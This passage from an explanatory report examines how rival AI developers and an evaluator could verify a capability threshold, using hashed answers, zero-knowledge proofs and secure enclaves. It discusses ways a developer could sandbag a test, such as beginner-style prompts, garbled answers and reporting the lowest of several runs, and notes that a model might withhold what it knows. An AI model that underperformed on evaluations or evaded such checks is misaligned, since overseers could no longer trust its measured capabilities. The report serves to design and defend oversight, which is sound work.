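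The three developers in the invented bargain could reduce this dependence by paying fixed shares into a common fund and drawing E by lot from a list that all three accept. E's income then wouldn't depend on pleasing A. They could also rotate evaluators. A new evaluator has no stake in defending its predecessor's verdict and may catch what the predecessor missed or hid, which gives every evaluator a reason to be careful.

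Rotation has drawbacks, though. Each new evaluator takes months to learn A's systems and adds to the number of people who have seen dangerous or valuable material. If every evaluator had an independent 2 per cent chance of leaking, the chance of at least one leak among five would be nearly 10 per cent. AI companies already worry that evaluators could carry secrets to competitors, and METR works inside both Anthropic and OpenAI. For B that overlap is an advantage, because the same people can apply the same standard to two rivals. Two evaluators with long, staggered terms might be a reasonable compromise.

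A duty to publish the verdict burdens A much less. E can keep every task and transcript secret and still announce "met" or "not met" on the agreed day. If A can veto the announcement, it will only want to block unfavorable verdicts, and B will again have to guess what silence means.

### The Project Glasswing agreements

Confidentiality terms can also silence people who were not hired as evaluators. In April 2026 Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to about 50 organisations so that they could find and fix flaws in important software. These partners were among the outsiders best placed to know what the model could do. In *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic promised that partners would share information with one another to the extent they were able, and that it would report publicly within 90 days.

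A dispute about their freedom to speak began with a *Wall Street Journal* report in mid-May. Digital Today and Gizmodo relay its claim that users had signed non-disclosure agreements with Anthropic that kept them from sharing information about cyber risks outside the programme. In CNA's *Anthropic to let partners share Mythos cybersecurity findings with others*, an Anthropic spokesperson said there was "never a specific Glasswing NDA", and that partners had asked for confidentiality protections, which Anthropic built into the agreements they signed.

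In both versions, the partners signed agreements with confidentiality terms, but the versions differ over what to call the terms and who wanted them. The partners had a reason to want secrecy. A bank that reveals that a model found dozens of flaws in its systems invites attackers to look there, and some partners had told Anthropic that they feared becoming targets. But secrecy about the findings could leave smaller companies exposed to the same flaws, which according to the *Journal* was why Anthropic changed course.

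That month Anthropic began telling partners that they could generally disclose their involvement and share findings, tools and code at their own discretion. Partners can now share these with other companies' security teams, regulators, government agencies, software maintainers, the press or the public, as long as they follow responsible disclosure norms, which usually means giving the software's maker time to fix it first.

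E's contract could specify from the start what E must keep secret, such as tasks, transcripts, weights and unrepaired flaws, and state that this duty doesn't cover the verdict or a warning to a regulator. If the clause covered everything E learned at A, E would be unsure whether it could even say that A had refused to show it something.

### When the evaluator is a government

A government doesn't need a developer's goodwill in the same way, because it can pass a law that compels access. But it has its own reasons to keep quiet about what a model can do. A model that can break into networks is useful to agencies that do the same, and a state that plans to use it may not want others to know how good it is. Anthropic said in April that it was discussing Mythos Preview's offensive and defensive capabilities with US officials, and by May the Pentagon was using the model to find and patch flaws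 across the government. The same government could therefore be both a checker and a customer, though nothing in this suggests that officials hid a result.

Secrecy laws make such a conflict hard to detect, since officials can classify the verdict along with the evidence. A foreign rival would also have little reason to believe A's government when it announced "not met". AISI's Mythos result is easier to accept partly because a British body tested an American company's model. An agreement could let a government classify anything except the verdict, or pair the government with a private evaluator whose verdict also counts.

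Secrecy can, however, help an intermediary get evidence in the first place. States often hold intelligence that another state is breaking the rules on nuclear weapons, but publishing it could expose a spy or show what their satellites can see. They may instead share it with an international body that can keep it secret and act on it. *The Disclosure Dilemma* (2019), by the political scientists Allison Carnegie and Austin Carson, examines this using cases of nuclear proliferation and data they collected on intelligence disclosures to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations' nuclear inspectorate. They found that after the agency got better at protecting intelligence, states shared more of it, and there were fewer suspected nuclear facilities.

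The second finding is harder to interpret than the first because inspectors also gained wider powers in the 1990s and the Cold War had just ended, so the agency's discretion may not fully explain it. One drawback, Carnegie and Carson point out, is that states with good intelligence gain quiet influence over whom the agency investigates.

The IAEA's informants were third parties, while METR and AISI get most of their evidence with the help of the company they are testing. E could also act on confidential tips, which the arrangements at Anthropic and OpenAI hardly provide for. C might learn from a source it can't expose that A has trained an undeclared model, or an employee at A might know of a test that A never reported. If E can then ask A for the relevant logs, nobody has to reveal the source. E shouldn't base a verdict on a tip alone, because informants can be wrong or dishonest. In 2003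 the IAEA found that documents it had received about Iraqi attempts to buy uranium from Niger were forgeries.

### Making outside verdicts compulsory

Anthropic and OpenAI give outside evaluators access voluntarily and could in principle withdraw it. Six companies made a public promise in the White House accord of September 2026. Anthropic describes it as a pledge to partner with independent external auditors or evaluators, and ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI's description, "independent assessments of our safety controls". The accord is also voluntary, and a company could satisfy either description without asking an evaluator whether its model had crossed a threshold.

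State legislation is a firmer basis, although it doesn't guarantee a verdict. The Decoder lists Illinois's SB 315, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act among the transparency bills that Anthropic backed. California's AB 1405, a bill introduced in 2025, provides for a state register of AI auditors and a way to report their misconduct. A register would help B judge whether E is reputable, but it wouldn't require A to give E access.

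The word "audit" also covers very different amounts of work. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a non-profit founded by the former OpenAI policy researcher Miles Brundage, has tried to distinguish them. In *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels. The lowest is a time-limited audit of particular systems, and the highest is continuous verification that should hold up even if the company is trying to deceive the auditor. If E announced "not met" at the lowest level, B would know that a hidden model could still exist. A, B and C could also bargain over which level to use, since each higher level costs more and exposes more information.

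Someone still needs the power to act on a verdict. The Decoder reports that Amodei's June 2026 essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, called for mandatory testing by qualified third parties in four areas: cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. A government agency could then block or withdraw a model that posed an unacceptable risk, much as aviation authorities can ground an aircraft. Under such a law, a verdict of "met" would bind A whether or not B and C kept to the agreement. It would bind B only if the same law applied to B. The power to block or withdraw models could stop A from scaling up only if it also covered models still in training.

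## Hashed answers and zero-knowledge proofs

When E announces a verdict, B has to trust E, but cryptography can reduce how much trust B needs. If the answers to a test are hashed, A can score its own model without holding the answer key. With a zero-knowledge proof, A could convince B that a score is correct without showing B the tasks, the answers or the model.

### Hashes, salt and slow hashing

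A hash function turns any text or file into a short fingerprint called a hash. The same input always gives the same hash, and a tiny change to the input gives a completely different one. With SHA-256, a common hash function, the hash of "hello" begins 2cf24dba and the hash of "Hello" begins 185f8db3. Nobody knows a practical way to recover a text from its hash, so an attacker has to guess a text, hash it, and see whether the result matches.

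Websites use hashes to check passwords without storing them. When someone signs up, the site hashes the password and keeps only the hash. At each login, it hashes whatever the user types and compares the result with the saved hash. A thief who steals the hashes still has to guess the passwords.

Guessing is harder if the site adds a salt, a piece of text that differs for each user, to the password before hashing it. Otherwise, a thief could hash a million common passwords once and look up every stolen hash in the resulting table, but the salt forces him to hash them again for each user. The site can also use a slow hash function, which is designed to need a lot of time and memory. Users will put up with a delay of half a second, but a thief making a billion guesses at that speed would need 16 years on one machine.

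None of this helps if the input is easy to guess. If the answer is either "yes" or "no", two guesses settle it.

### The hashmark protocol

Bricman (2023), in *Hashmarks*, applied these techniques to dangerous-capability tests. Test-makers usually publish a benchmark with its answers, but a published set of questions and correct answers on bioterrorism would be a handbook. In a hashmark, anyone can read the questions, but the answers appear only as hashes. The protocol has four steps:

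1. Each expert writes questions and answers in their own field. They hash each answer with a slow function, using the question as the salt, and send the questions and hashes to an auditor.
2. The auditor sends each expert the other experts' questions, without the hashes. The experts answer those they are confident about, leave the rest blank, hash their answers in the same way and send them back.
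3. The auditor discards questions that too few experts answered, and questions on which the experts' hashes disagree.
4. The auditor publishes the remaining questions with their hashed answers. Anyone with a model can ask it the questions, hash its answers and count the matches.

The auditor can check that experts agree without reading what they wrote, because identical answers to the same question have identical hashes. The developer never receives the answers either, so it can't leak them or accidentally train on them.

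### Guessing the answers

Bricman suggests settings for a slow hash function, argon2id, that make each hash take about a minute on one core of an ordinary processor. If the answer to a question is one chemical from a list of 100,000, hashing the whole list takes 100,000 minutes, or about 69 days, on one core. But an attacker who splits the list among 1,000 cores would finish in 100 minutes. Assuming a core rents for 5 cents an hour, the search costs about $83 regardless of how many cores the attacker uses.

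A language model makes the search much shorter. If the right answer is among its top 100 guesses, one core needs at most 100 minutes to find it, which costs about 8 cents. A hundred such questions would cost $8. The auditor could make the hash ten times slower, but that would raise the attacker's total to only $83 and would slow honest testing too. With ten attempts at each of 100 questions, A would need a week on one core instead of 17 hours.

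The protocol's main weakness is that someone can use the published hash to check a model's guesses. If a model lists 100 candidate answers and one is right, the list is of limited use to someone who would have to try each in a laboratory. With the hash, they can find the right one without that work, so an unreliable model becomes reliable for that question.

Bricman replies that a hashmark only has to make cracking the answers less attractive than other ways of getting the same knowledge. He adds that a model that finds an answer in a few guesses arguably had some of the knowledge already, though he accepts that this is a matter of degree. His argument is fair for a model that needs three guesses but much weaker for one that needs 100.

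He considers a protocol that would reveal only how many answers are right, not which ones. This doesn't solve the problem, because an attacker can change one answer and see whether the count goes up or down.

### Other limits of hashmarks

Answers must match exactly, because "sodium chloride" and "table salt" have unrelated hashes. Each question therefore needs a single unambiguous answer, such as a chemical's standard name or the text code for its structure. The answer must also be hard to guess. These requirements mean that a hashmark, like WMDP, mainly tests factual knowledge. It leaves out most of what a weapon-maker would want from a model, such as a plan, a diagnosis of a failed experiment, or advice on adapting a method.

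Hashed answers work better for hacking tasks. The answer can be a secret string, as in ExploitGym, and if the string is random, no list or model will help anyone guess it. But someone other than the developer has to run the target machine, because whoever controls it can read the string.

The questions are public, which creates an attention hazard because they can point people toward dangerous topics. According to a report on al-Qaeda's files that Bricman cites, the group took up biological weapons only after its enemies repeatedly said they were easy to make. Bricman suggests adding less sensitive questions as decoys, but this makes the score harder to interpret. If only 10 of 100 questions matter, a model could score 90 while missing all 10, or score 10 by answering only those.

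The protocol also can't detect a model that withholds what it knows or a developer that lies about the result. Bricman says hashmarks are useful only to people who honestly want to learn about a model they can run themselves.

A could prove that its model knows 60 answers by showing them to somebody. But to keep scaling, A needs to prove that the model doesn't know them, and it can't do that in the same way.

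### How a zero-knowledge proof works

A zero-knowledge proof convinces a checker that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Bricman hoped that such proofs might one day stop developers from misreporting their scores.

Suppose a colour-blind inspector has a red ball and a green ball that look identical to her. You want to prove that their colours differ without telling her which is which. She holds them behind her back, swaps them or leaves them as they are, shows them to you again, and asks whether she swapped them. You can always tell if the colours differ, but if they are the same, you have to guess, and you will be right half the time. A bluffer has less than a one-in-a-million chance of answering correctly 20 times in a row. The inspector learns only that the colours differ, since she already knew the right answer to each of her questions.

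Similar random challenges can catch errors in a computation. A language model produces its output through a huge number of additions and multiplications, and A can write each as an equation, for example that a secret weight multiplied by an input equals some intermediate value. Let e₁ be the amount by which the first equation fails, e₂ the amount by which the second fails, and so on. If A computed everything correctly, all of these errors are zero. In a simplified version of the method, A first commits to all its secret values, so that it can't change them later. The checker then picks a random number *r*, and A proves that

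e₁ + e₂r + e₃r² + … + eₙrⁿ⁻¹ = 0

If any error is nonzero, at most n − 1 values of *r* satisfy this equation. With a trillion equations and 2¹²⁴ possible values of *r*, a cheat would succeed about 5 times in 10²⁶. Further steps keep the secret values hidden and the proof short.

The checker doesn't need to be present, because A can calculate *r* from a hash of the values it has committed to, and A can't predict or control that hash in any useful way. The result is a file anyone can check at any time. Cryptographers call a short proof of this kind a zk-SNARK.

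### Proving a test score

*Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) uses zero-knowledge proofs to show that a private model earned a stated score. The developer publishes a hash of the model's weights and runs the model on the test as usual. For each question, it then computes a proof that a model whose weights have that hash gives that output for that input, and then combines the proofs into a score.

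Publishing all the proofs in a bundle and letting readers add up the score takes the least computation. But the bundle includes every output, so for a dangerous test it would reveal the dangerous answers. A would instead need one further proof that verifies all the others and the marking of the answers while revealing only the result, which takes more computation. A could even withhold its exact score by proving that the total is below 60 without revealing whether it is 20 or 58. This would keep B from learning that the race is close.

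If a customer challenges an answer after the test, the developer can use the same hash to prove that the answer came from the model that earned the score. South and colleagues call this "predict, then prove", because the customer gets the answer at once and the proof, which takes longer to produce, later. A late proof shows that the developer has a model that gives this answer, but not that the developer used that model at the time. Enough random challenges would make cheating hard to sustain.

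They tested only small models:

| Model | Parameters (weights) | Time to prove one output | Size of proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image classifier | 19,800 | 3.1 seconds | 15 KB |
| Older type of language model (LSTM) | 29,000 | 35 seconds | 41 KB |
| Image generator | 1,065,000 | 142 seconds | 1.9 MB |
| nanoGPT, a small modern language model | 250,000 | 2,781 seconds | 0.7 MB |

Proving time depends more on the number of equations than on the number of weights, which is why nanoGPT took much longer than the larger image generator. Each token needed its own proof, which took 46 minutes to generate and less than 3 seconds to check. At that rate, proofs for 1,000 tokens would take 32 days unless the developer generated many proofs at once. The prover also needed a 219-gigabyte key file.

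### Proofs for large language models

Proving has since become much faster. The table converts published figures to the time needed for 1,000 tokens.

| System | Model | Time to prove 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| zkLLM (2024) | 13 billion parameters | Under 7.5 minutes |
| zkPyTorch (2025) | Llama 3, 8 billion | 42 hours |
| VerInf | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion | 14.3 hours |
| Sable (2026) | Qwen2.5, 32 billion | 23 seconds |
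| FlashProve (2026) | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion | 9 seconds |

These times come from different hardware and cover slightly different claims, so only large gaps mean much. The figures for zkLLM and zkPyTorch come from *Toward Web 4.0* (2026). The zkPyTorch figure is particularly weak evidence, since noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* traces it to a preprint that reported a run on one processor core and described no experimental setup. zkLLM's proofs are very small. In a test on the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) recorded a 183-kilobyte proof that took 388 seconds to make and just over 2 seconds to check.

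Anthropic developed FlashProve with collaborators at EPFL, MIT and StarkWare. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026), published on 2 November, suggests that such proofs could help check compliance with limits on the pace of AI development. FlashProve proves about 110 tokens a second on one H100, a chip widely used for AI, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026). A proof for 1,024 tokens is 18.78 megabytes, and an ordinary processor can check it in about 20 seconds. A developer must first spend 39 minutes committing to each model's weights, and can then prove about 16 million requests. Proving takes 72 to 94 times as much computing per chip as running the model normally.

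VerInf is the natural comparison for FlashProve because both used the same model. FlashProve's time is more than 5,000 times shorter. The VerInf figure comes from Anthropic's report, as relayed in Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026). Infobae also mentions Attestable, a company that claims 53 to 77 tokens a second on a different model but has not published its code.

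*Sable* (Solberg, 2026) describes a system that proves 4,096 tokens in 92.5 seconds for 6.4 cents. The system isn't zero-knowledge, because each proof reveals a little about the computation. Solberg estimates that about 20,000 proofs would reveal a closed model's weights, and he recommends the system for models whose weights are already public.

In September, before FlashProve came out, *Beyond Training* (2026), a review of governance tools, rated zero-knowledge proofs of inference "Requires R&D" because they were far too expensive to be commercially viable at frontier scale. An overhead of 72 to 94 times would still rule out proving every reply to every customer. But a capability test is a tiny part of what a developer does with a model, so A can accept a much higher overhead per token for it.

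### What proving the 100 tasks would cost

The table applies FlashProve's rate of 110 tokens a second to three versions of the invented test, with ten attempts at each task and an assumed rent of $3 an hour for an H100.

| Tokens per attempt | Total tokens | Time on one H100 | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 (a short answer) | 1 million | 2.5 hours | $8 |
| 50,000 (long reasoning) | 50 million | 5.3 days | $380 |
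| 100 million (AISI's cap for its simulated network attack) | 100 billion | 29 years | $760,000 |

A large developer could pay any of these bills and spread the work over thousands of chips. Only the short answers, however, fit within FlashProve's current limit of 1,024 tokens. The other rows assume that the cost per token stays the same in longer texts, but Solberg's measurements suggest that it rises. Sable took 253 seconds to prove four texts of 4,096 tokens and 398 seconds to prove one text of 16,384, or 57 per cent longer for the same number of tokens. The figures also assume that A's model needs about as much computation per token as Llama 4 Maverick, which uses only about 17 billion of its 400 billion parameters at a time. They exclude the cost of the final proof, which marks the answers and hides them.

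Proving the result of a short question-and-answer test already takes little computation, but no published system can yet do this for a test in which a model works with tools for hours. Tests with tools also raise another problem, because the proof covers what the model wrote but not what happened when it ran a program. South and colleagues note that to prove a hidden score on a coding test, a developer would also have to prove that each program ran correctly. For tasks that involve people or laboratory equipment, the proof can't cover how the people or equipment responded, which is the most important part of the result.

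### When the developer wants a low score

Most of these systems are for customers who worry that a provider has switched to a cheaper model. B worries instead that A will make a strong model look weak, so a proof that satisfies a customer may not satisfy B.

Song (2026) points out in *FlashProve-Next* that systems like FlashProve prove the behaviour of an integer version of a model rather than the original. Models normally run on floating-point numbers, whose rounding varies with the hardware and software, while the proofs need exact integer arithmetic. In Solberg's tests, the integer version picked the same next token as the original 86.3 per cent of the time. If each choice were independent, the two would agree on all of a 100-token answer less than once in a million times. Ticong reports in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* that none of 192 ordinary replies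 matched FlashProve's integer model at every token.

This is a serious problem for a customer, because an honest provider may be unable to prove that it gave a reply. A capability test is easier, since A can run it on the integer version from the start. B then needs to know how much ability the model loses in the conversion. Solberg found that the integer versions of two newer Qwen models scored within 1.6 percentage points of the originals on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, and within 1.7 on a mathematics test. A gap that small matters only near the threshold, and the agreement could allow for it by requiring A to stop at 58.

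Song's own system keeps the original arithmetic and checks random samples of the work. It is a poor fit for a capability trigger because, at the default setting, A's proof would pass even if almost half the tokens broke the model's rule for choosing words. Swapping models to save money would usually affect far more tokens than that, but A could spoil a correct answer by changing one number. Lowering the limit to 10 per cent means proving takes 6.6 times as much work, and A can still spoil every answer.

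A could also run the test five times and prove only the lowest score. Sable partly prevents this by also proving the random choices the model makes when it writes. These depend on a seed, a starting number that the checker can help to set. If A has to commit to the weights, prompts and tasks before B supplies the seed, A gets only one result. FlashProve proves only the most likely next token, so the output isn't random, but A also couldn't prove the result of a test that allows ten varied attempts.

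The proof then establishes how A computed the score and ties that score to one set of weights. It doesn't show that A has no stronger model, or that A's prompts elicited this model's best performance. A could commit to a prompt that tells the model to answer like a beginner, and the proof would still be valid. If the prompts and tools are secret too, B needs someone to read them.

FlashProve hides a model's weights but not its architecture. According to Infobae, Anthropic warns that the time taken to make a proof might also leak information about the weights. The mathematical guarantees apply to the protocol but don't automatically extend to the fast code developers would use. Help Net Security notes that the team doesn't promise that its paper, formal protocol and code all match.

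### Who vouches for the test

South and colleagues say that proved scores on a private benchmark are "information-free in a vacuum". For example, A could prove that its model solved 52 of the 100 tasks in a file with a given hash, but the file could contain 52 simple sums and 48 questions that nobody can answer.

Such scores can still be useful for comparing models. If A proves that one model scored 31 and a later one scored 52 on the same hashed file, B knows the later model is better at whatever tasks the file contains. A can also prove simple facts about the file, such as that it contains 100 different tasks. But A can't prove that the tasks measure the ability to help make a pathogen, because nobody can write that claim as an equation. Someone B trusts has to read the tasks, say what they measure, and publish the hash of the approved file.

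E no longer needs A's weights or computer logs, and only has to vouch for one test that A, B and C all use. A regulator could do the same for a whole industry, as South and colleagues suggest. The marking also has to follow a rule that a computer can apply. If it takes expert judgement, the proof can cover only the steps before that judgement.

A has to see the tasks to run its model on them, so the proof hides them from B and the public but not from A. A could train its next model on the tasks, so E should write new ones for the next round. A could also train the current model to fail them, so A should have to commit to its weights before it receives the tasks. E could give A only hashes of the answers, as in a hashmark. But A would then have to include the hashing in its proof, and proving a hash function designed to be slow would take a great deal of computation.

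A secure enclave, a protected part of a chip, could run the test without revealing the tasks to A, using less computation than a proof. Song says such hardware shifts trust to the chip's maker.

### Proving that a software flaw exists

When the target is public software, nobody has to vouch for a secret test. *Cheesecloth* (Cuéllar, Harris and colleagues, 2023) describes a tool for proving that a program has a security flaw without showing how to trigger it. The prover has an input that makes the program misbehave, for example by reading memory it shouldn't. The tool translates the program's run on that input into equations, and the prover shows that it knows a secret input that satisfies them. A checker with a copy of the program learns that such an input exists, but not what it is.

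They demonstrated this on flaws in old versions of real software. One was Heartbleed, a flaw in the OpenSSL encryption library that let outsiders read parts of a server's memory. Another was a memory flaw in FFmpeg, a widely used video program.

A real program may execute a vast number of instructions, so the tool simplifies the parts of a run that don't depend on the secret input. It also lets the prover disclose some information about which parts of the code ran. This disclosure reduces the computation needed for the proof but shows an attacker where to look.

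OpenAI might have used such a proof to confirm the unknown flaws it said Astra had found, without waiting for the software's maintainers to publish fixes. However, a browser or an operating system is much larger than the programs in *Cheesecloth*. The proof, like a published fix, also wouldn't show that Astra had worked unaided. Naming the software would create an attention hazard, because attackers would know for certain that it had a serious flaw. OpenAI could instead give the proof privately to a government, or publish only a hash of the attack and reveal the attack after the flaw was fixed.

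For the three developers, this kind of proof can show that a model has found a dangerous flaw, if someone can also prove that the model was what found it, but it can't show that A's model is unable to find one.

### Checking a warhead without seeing its design

Arms-control inspectors may need to confirm that an object is a genuine nuclear warhead without learning how it is built. *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (Glaser, Barak and Goldston, 2014) proposed comparing the object with a reference warhead that the inspectors already trust, perhaps one they chose at random from a deployed missile.

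A beam of neutrons passes through the object and reaches an array of detectors. The pattern of counts would normally reveal the design, as an X-ray would. To prevent this, the owner secretly preloads each detector with the difference between an agreed total and the count expected from a genuine warhead. Suppose the agreed total is 1,000 and a genuine warhead lets 300 neutrons through to one detector. The owner preloads that detector with 700. A genuine warhead then brings every detector to about 1,000, so the inspector sees no pattern that reveals the design. If a fake lets 450 neutrons through to the same detector, the total is 1,150, which exposes the fake.

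The owner could try to cheat by loading the detectors to suit a fake. The inspector therefore decides at random which set of detectors goes behind the reference warhead and which goes behind the object being inspected. Detectors loaded for the fake have an even chance of ending up behind the reference, where the picture would not be blank. After ten rounds, a cheating owner would have about one chance in a thousand of going undetected. The random choice serves the same purpose as the inspector's hidden swap of the two balls.

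The 2014 paper relied on computer simulations. *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification* (Philippe and colleagues, 2016) reports a test of the idea with real neutrons. The experiment compared arrangements of aluminium and steel cubes, using detectors in which neutrons leave bubbles that people can count without electronics. The system could detect whether two arrangements matched without revealing what they were. This showed that the physics works, but the experiment involved no warhead and did not show that two governments could agree on a reference warhead and keep track of it. The reference matters because if the owner supplied a fake, every matching fake would pass.

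AI models are easier to compare than warheads in one respect. Two warheads of the same design always differ slightly, but two copies of a model's weights are identical, so a checker with access to both can compare their hashes. However, a match would show only that the two models are the same. Inspectors can use a real warhead taken from a missile as their reference, but B has no model known to be exactly at the threshold to compare with A's.

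## Running a secret test on a secret model in a secure enclave

To prove its score with a zero-knowledge proof, A has to see the tasks, and it could then train its next model on them. If E keeps the tasks and runs the test itself, A has to give E its weights. A secure enclave, whose memory the machine's operator can't read, could avoid both problems. A sends in the model and E the tasks, the test runs inside, and only the result comes out.

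At present the evaluator usually takes a bigger risk than the developer. The position paper *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that existing arrangements protect evaluators' secrets especially poorly. An evaluator who tests a closed model through the developer's online service sends the developer every question in readable form. The developer may promise not to keep the questions, but the evaluator can't check, and they can end up in training data by accident. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites a study that found strong evidence of leaked test data in about half of the 31 models examined.

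### How attestation works

Before E sends the tasks, it needs to know that the enclave is real and that the software inside won't pass the tasks on to A. The chip provides evidence of both through attestation, a signed statement of which software it is running.

The signature depends on secret numbers that the manufacturer burns into each chip. The chip uses these numbers to derive a private key for signing and a public key that anyone can use to check its signatures. The manufacturer publishes a certificate for each public key, so E can tell a genuine chip from a program that imitates one, unless the secret numbers leak or the manufacturer mishandles the keys it uses to sign certificates.

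Each time an enclave starts, the chip creates a separate key and uses it to encrypt everything the enclave holds in memory. The key stays in dedicated hardware, and the chip destroys it when the enclave stops. An employee of the cloud company who copied the memory would get only scrambled data.

Encrypted memory doesn't protect E's tasks if the software in the enclave sends them to A. The system therefore hashes each layer of software as it loads, from the firmware up to the test program, and the chip signs the list of hashes, called a measurement. The signed statement also contains a new public key for that run, which E can use to encrypt the tasks so that only this enclave, running this software, can read them.

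E can't tell from a hash alone what the software does. It also needs the source code and a way to build from it exactly the same file as the one in the enclave. Two builds of the same program often differ slightly, for example because each records the time it was made, so their hashes don't match. With a reproducible build, everyone who starts from the same source code gets an identical file. E can then read the code, build it and compare the hashes, or have somebody it trusts do so. If the software has been substituted, one honest person can expose this by publishing the mismatch.

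A and E then each request an attestation that includes a random number of their choosing, so that nobody can pass off an old attestation as new. They check the signature and compare every hash with the one they expect. A releases the weights only if its own checks pass, and E does the same with the tasks.

They can't rebuild the lowest layers, such as the processor's internal code, because chip makers don't publish the source code. But the signed report includes the version numbers of these layers, so E can refuse a chip that runs a version with known flaws.

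### When both sides also hide their code

Suppose two millionaires want to know who is richer without revealing their bank balances. They could agree on a short public program, check that an enclave is running it, and send in their balances. The program would output the richer one's name and delete everything else.

A capability test is harder to arrange because the programs may be secret too. The code that runs A's model may contain trade secrets, and E's marking code may reveal the test. Neither side should approve a program it can't read, since that program might copy that side's secrets out of the enclave.

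Trask and colleagues' solution works because even secret code is made of well-known elementary operations, such as adding two tables of numbers. A can black out the sensitive lines of its code, and a tool confirms that those lines use only operations from an agreed list. If no operation on the list can send data anywhere, E knows that the hidden lines can't leak the tasks, even though it doesn't know what those lines calculate.

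This protects E's tasks better than it protects the score. A wants to stay below 60 and could use permitted additions and multiplications to garble some of the model's answers. Someone both A and B trust would have to read the hidden lines to rule that out.

A has a similar worry that E's code could leak the model's weights, and it can reduce that risk by limiting the enclave's output. A total from 0 to 100 has 101 possible values, which is less than 7 bits of information, so even rigged marking code could leak almost nothing about the weights in one run. If E received every answer in full, its code could disguise pieces of the weights as answers.

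### The trial with Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite

On 27 August 2026, Google DeepMind announced the first such test of a closed commercial model in Isaac, Messing and Lum's *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*. AVERI, the auditing non-profit, tested Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, one of Google's smaller models, in an enclave on Google's cloud with a single NVIDIA H100. Trask and colleagues give the technical details in a report on the trial.

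AVERI used a reserve set of prompts from AILuminate, a safety benchmark made by the industry consortium MLCommons. No model had ever processed these prompts, which covered chemical, biological, nuclear and other weapons, as well as cyberattacks, hate speech, self-harm and violent crime. OpenMined, the non-profit whose software managed the uploads and approvals, reports in *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* that AVERI couldn't see the model's weights, and Google DeepMind couldn't see the prompts or the answers. AVERI's staff decrypted and judged the answers. Singapore's AI Safety Institute then tested the same model with its own private prompts, designed to draw out content that would be harmful in Singapore.

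The trial showed that separate organisations would trust an enclave with real secrets, but none of these three accounts gives a score from either test, so readers can't tell how Gemini performed. The prompts are also better suited to testing whether a model gives harmful answers than to measuring what it could do with its refusals removed, and a capability trigger depends on the latter.

Trask and colleagues acknowledge that the enclave fell short of their design. Google's code for running Gemini included proprietary operations, and replacing them all with open-source ones would have taken too much engineering work. AVERI therefore couldn't inspect all the code or have it checked against an agreed list, but it knowingly accepted this. The source code of the enclave's operating system is public, but outsiders can't reproduce individual builds because the build process uses private signing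 keys. Google's own services also signed and verified the attestation.

The last of these matters most for a capability trigger. An enclave normally protects its users as long as the cloud operator and the chip maker don't collude against them. Here Google ran the cloud, owned the model and vouched for the enclave, so AVERI was relying on Google for part of its protection against Google. Nothing suggests that Google abused this position, and the enclave still made it much less likely that the prompts would accidentally end up in training data. But B, which suspects A of cheating on purpose, would want someone other than A to run the machines and check the attestation.

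A smaller trial in 2024 came closer to that. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* (Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues) describes how Anthropic and the UK's AISI ran a test on Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft and NVIDIA checked the attestation, so neither Anthropic nor AISI vouched for the enclave. But the trial put no secrets at risk, because the model was GPT-2, which was already public, and the test was five rows from a public set of biology questions.

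The 2024 trial took 28 minutes and 3 seconds, with everyone on the same call. Transferring the files, running the test and delivering the result took 1 minute and 11 seconds, and people spent the rest of the time agreeing on what to run. The 2026 trial confirmed that legal agreements and code review are the main bottleneck. A, B and C could do most of that work before any model comes near 60, and repeat it only when the software changes.

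### A registry that the public can check

Only the parties to the double-blind trial learned its result. If AVERI had announced a score, everyone else would have had to take its word for it. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) proposes publishing each result in a public registry along with the evidence needed to check it.

The protocol starts with an optional step for models that are too large for the enclave. An enclave compresses the model by storing each weight less precisely, then publishes the hashes of both versions so that others can tell which original the compressed model came from. In the audit, the developer uploads the model to a fresh enclave and the auditor uploads the test. The enclave runs the test and publishes a signed result tied to the hashes of the model and the test. The third step protects customers when they later send the model a question.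 An enclave confirms that the model's hash matches the one in the registry, and signs the answer to show that it came from the model with the published result.

B, or a journalist or foreign government, could then look up A's entry, check the chip's signature and rebuild the enclave's software from its source code. If everything matched, they would know that a model with one hash had scored 52 on a test with another hash, without seeing the model or the test. They would still need E to say what the test measures. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* describes a related system already in commercial use, which handles customers' AI requests in enclaves on Google's cloud and lets outside researchers verify its privacy protections.

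A registry can also discourage A from running the test five times and reporting the lowest score. In Schnabl and colleagues' protocol, the enclave publishes its first attestation before anyone uploads a model or a test. If the registry keeps these attestations, everyone can see when a run has started but produced no result. The agreement could treat the trigger as met after such a run unless E confirmed an innocent fault. Without that rule, if A hosted the enclave, A could avoid the trigger by blocking a bad result before it reached the registry.

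### What it costs

Schnabl and colleagues tried their protocol on Llama 3.1 8B, a small public model, with 500 prompts from each of three public benchmarks covering general knowledge, summarising and toxic language. They used Amazon's enclaves, which run on ordinary processors rather than the graphics chips (GPUs) that normally run AI models.

| Set-up | Tokens per second | Cost per 100,000 tokens | Score on general knowledge |
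|---|---|---|---|
| Enclave, four processor cores | 1.84 | $5.80 | 51.4% |
| No enclave, four cores | 2.04 | $2.61 | 52.6% |
| No enclave, eight cores | 3.54 | $3.01 | 48.6% |
| No enclave, GPU, uncompressed model | 202 | $0.12 | 58.9% |

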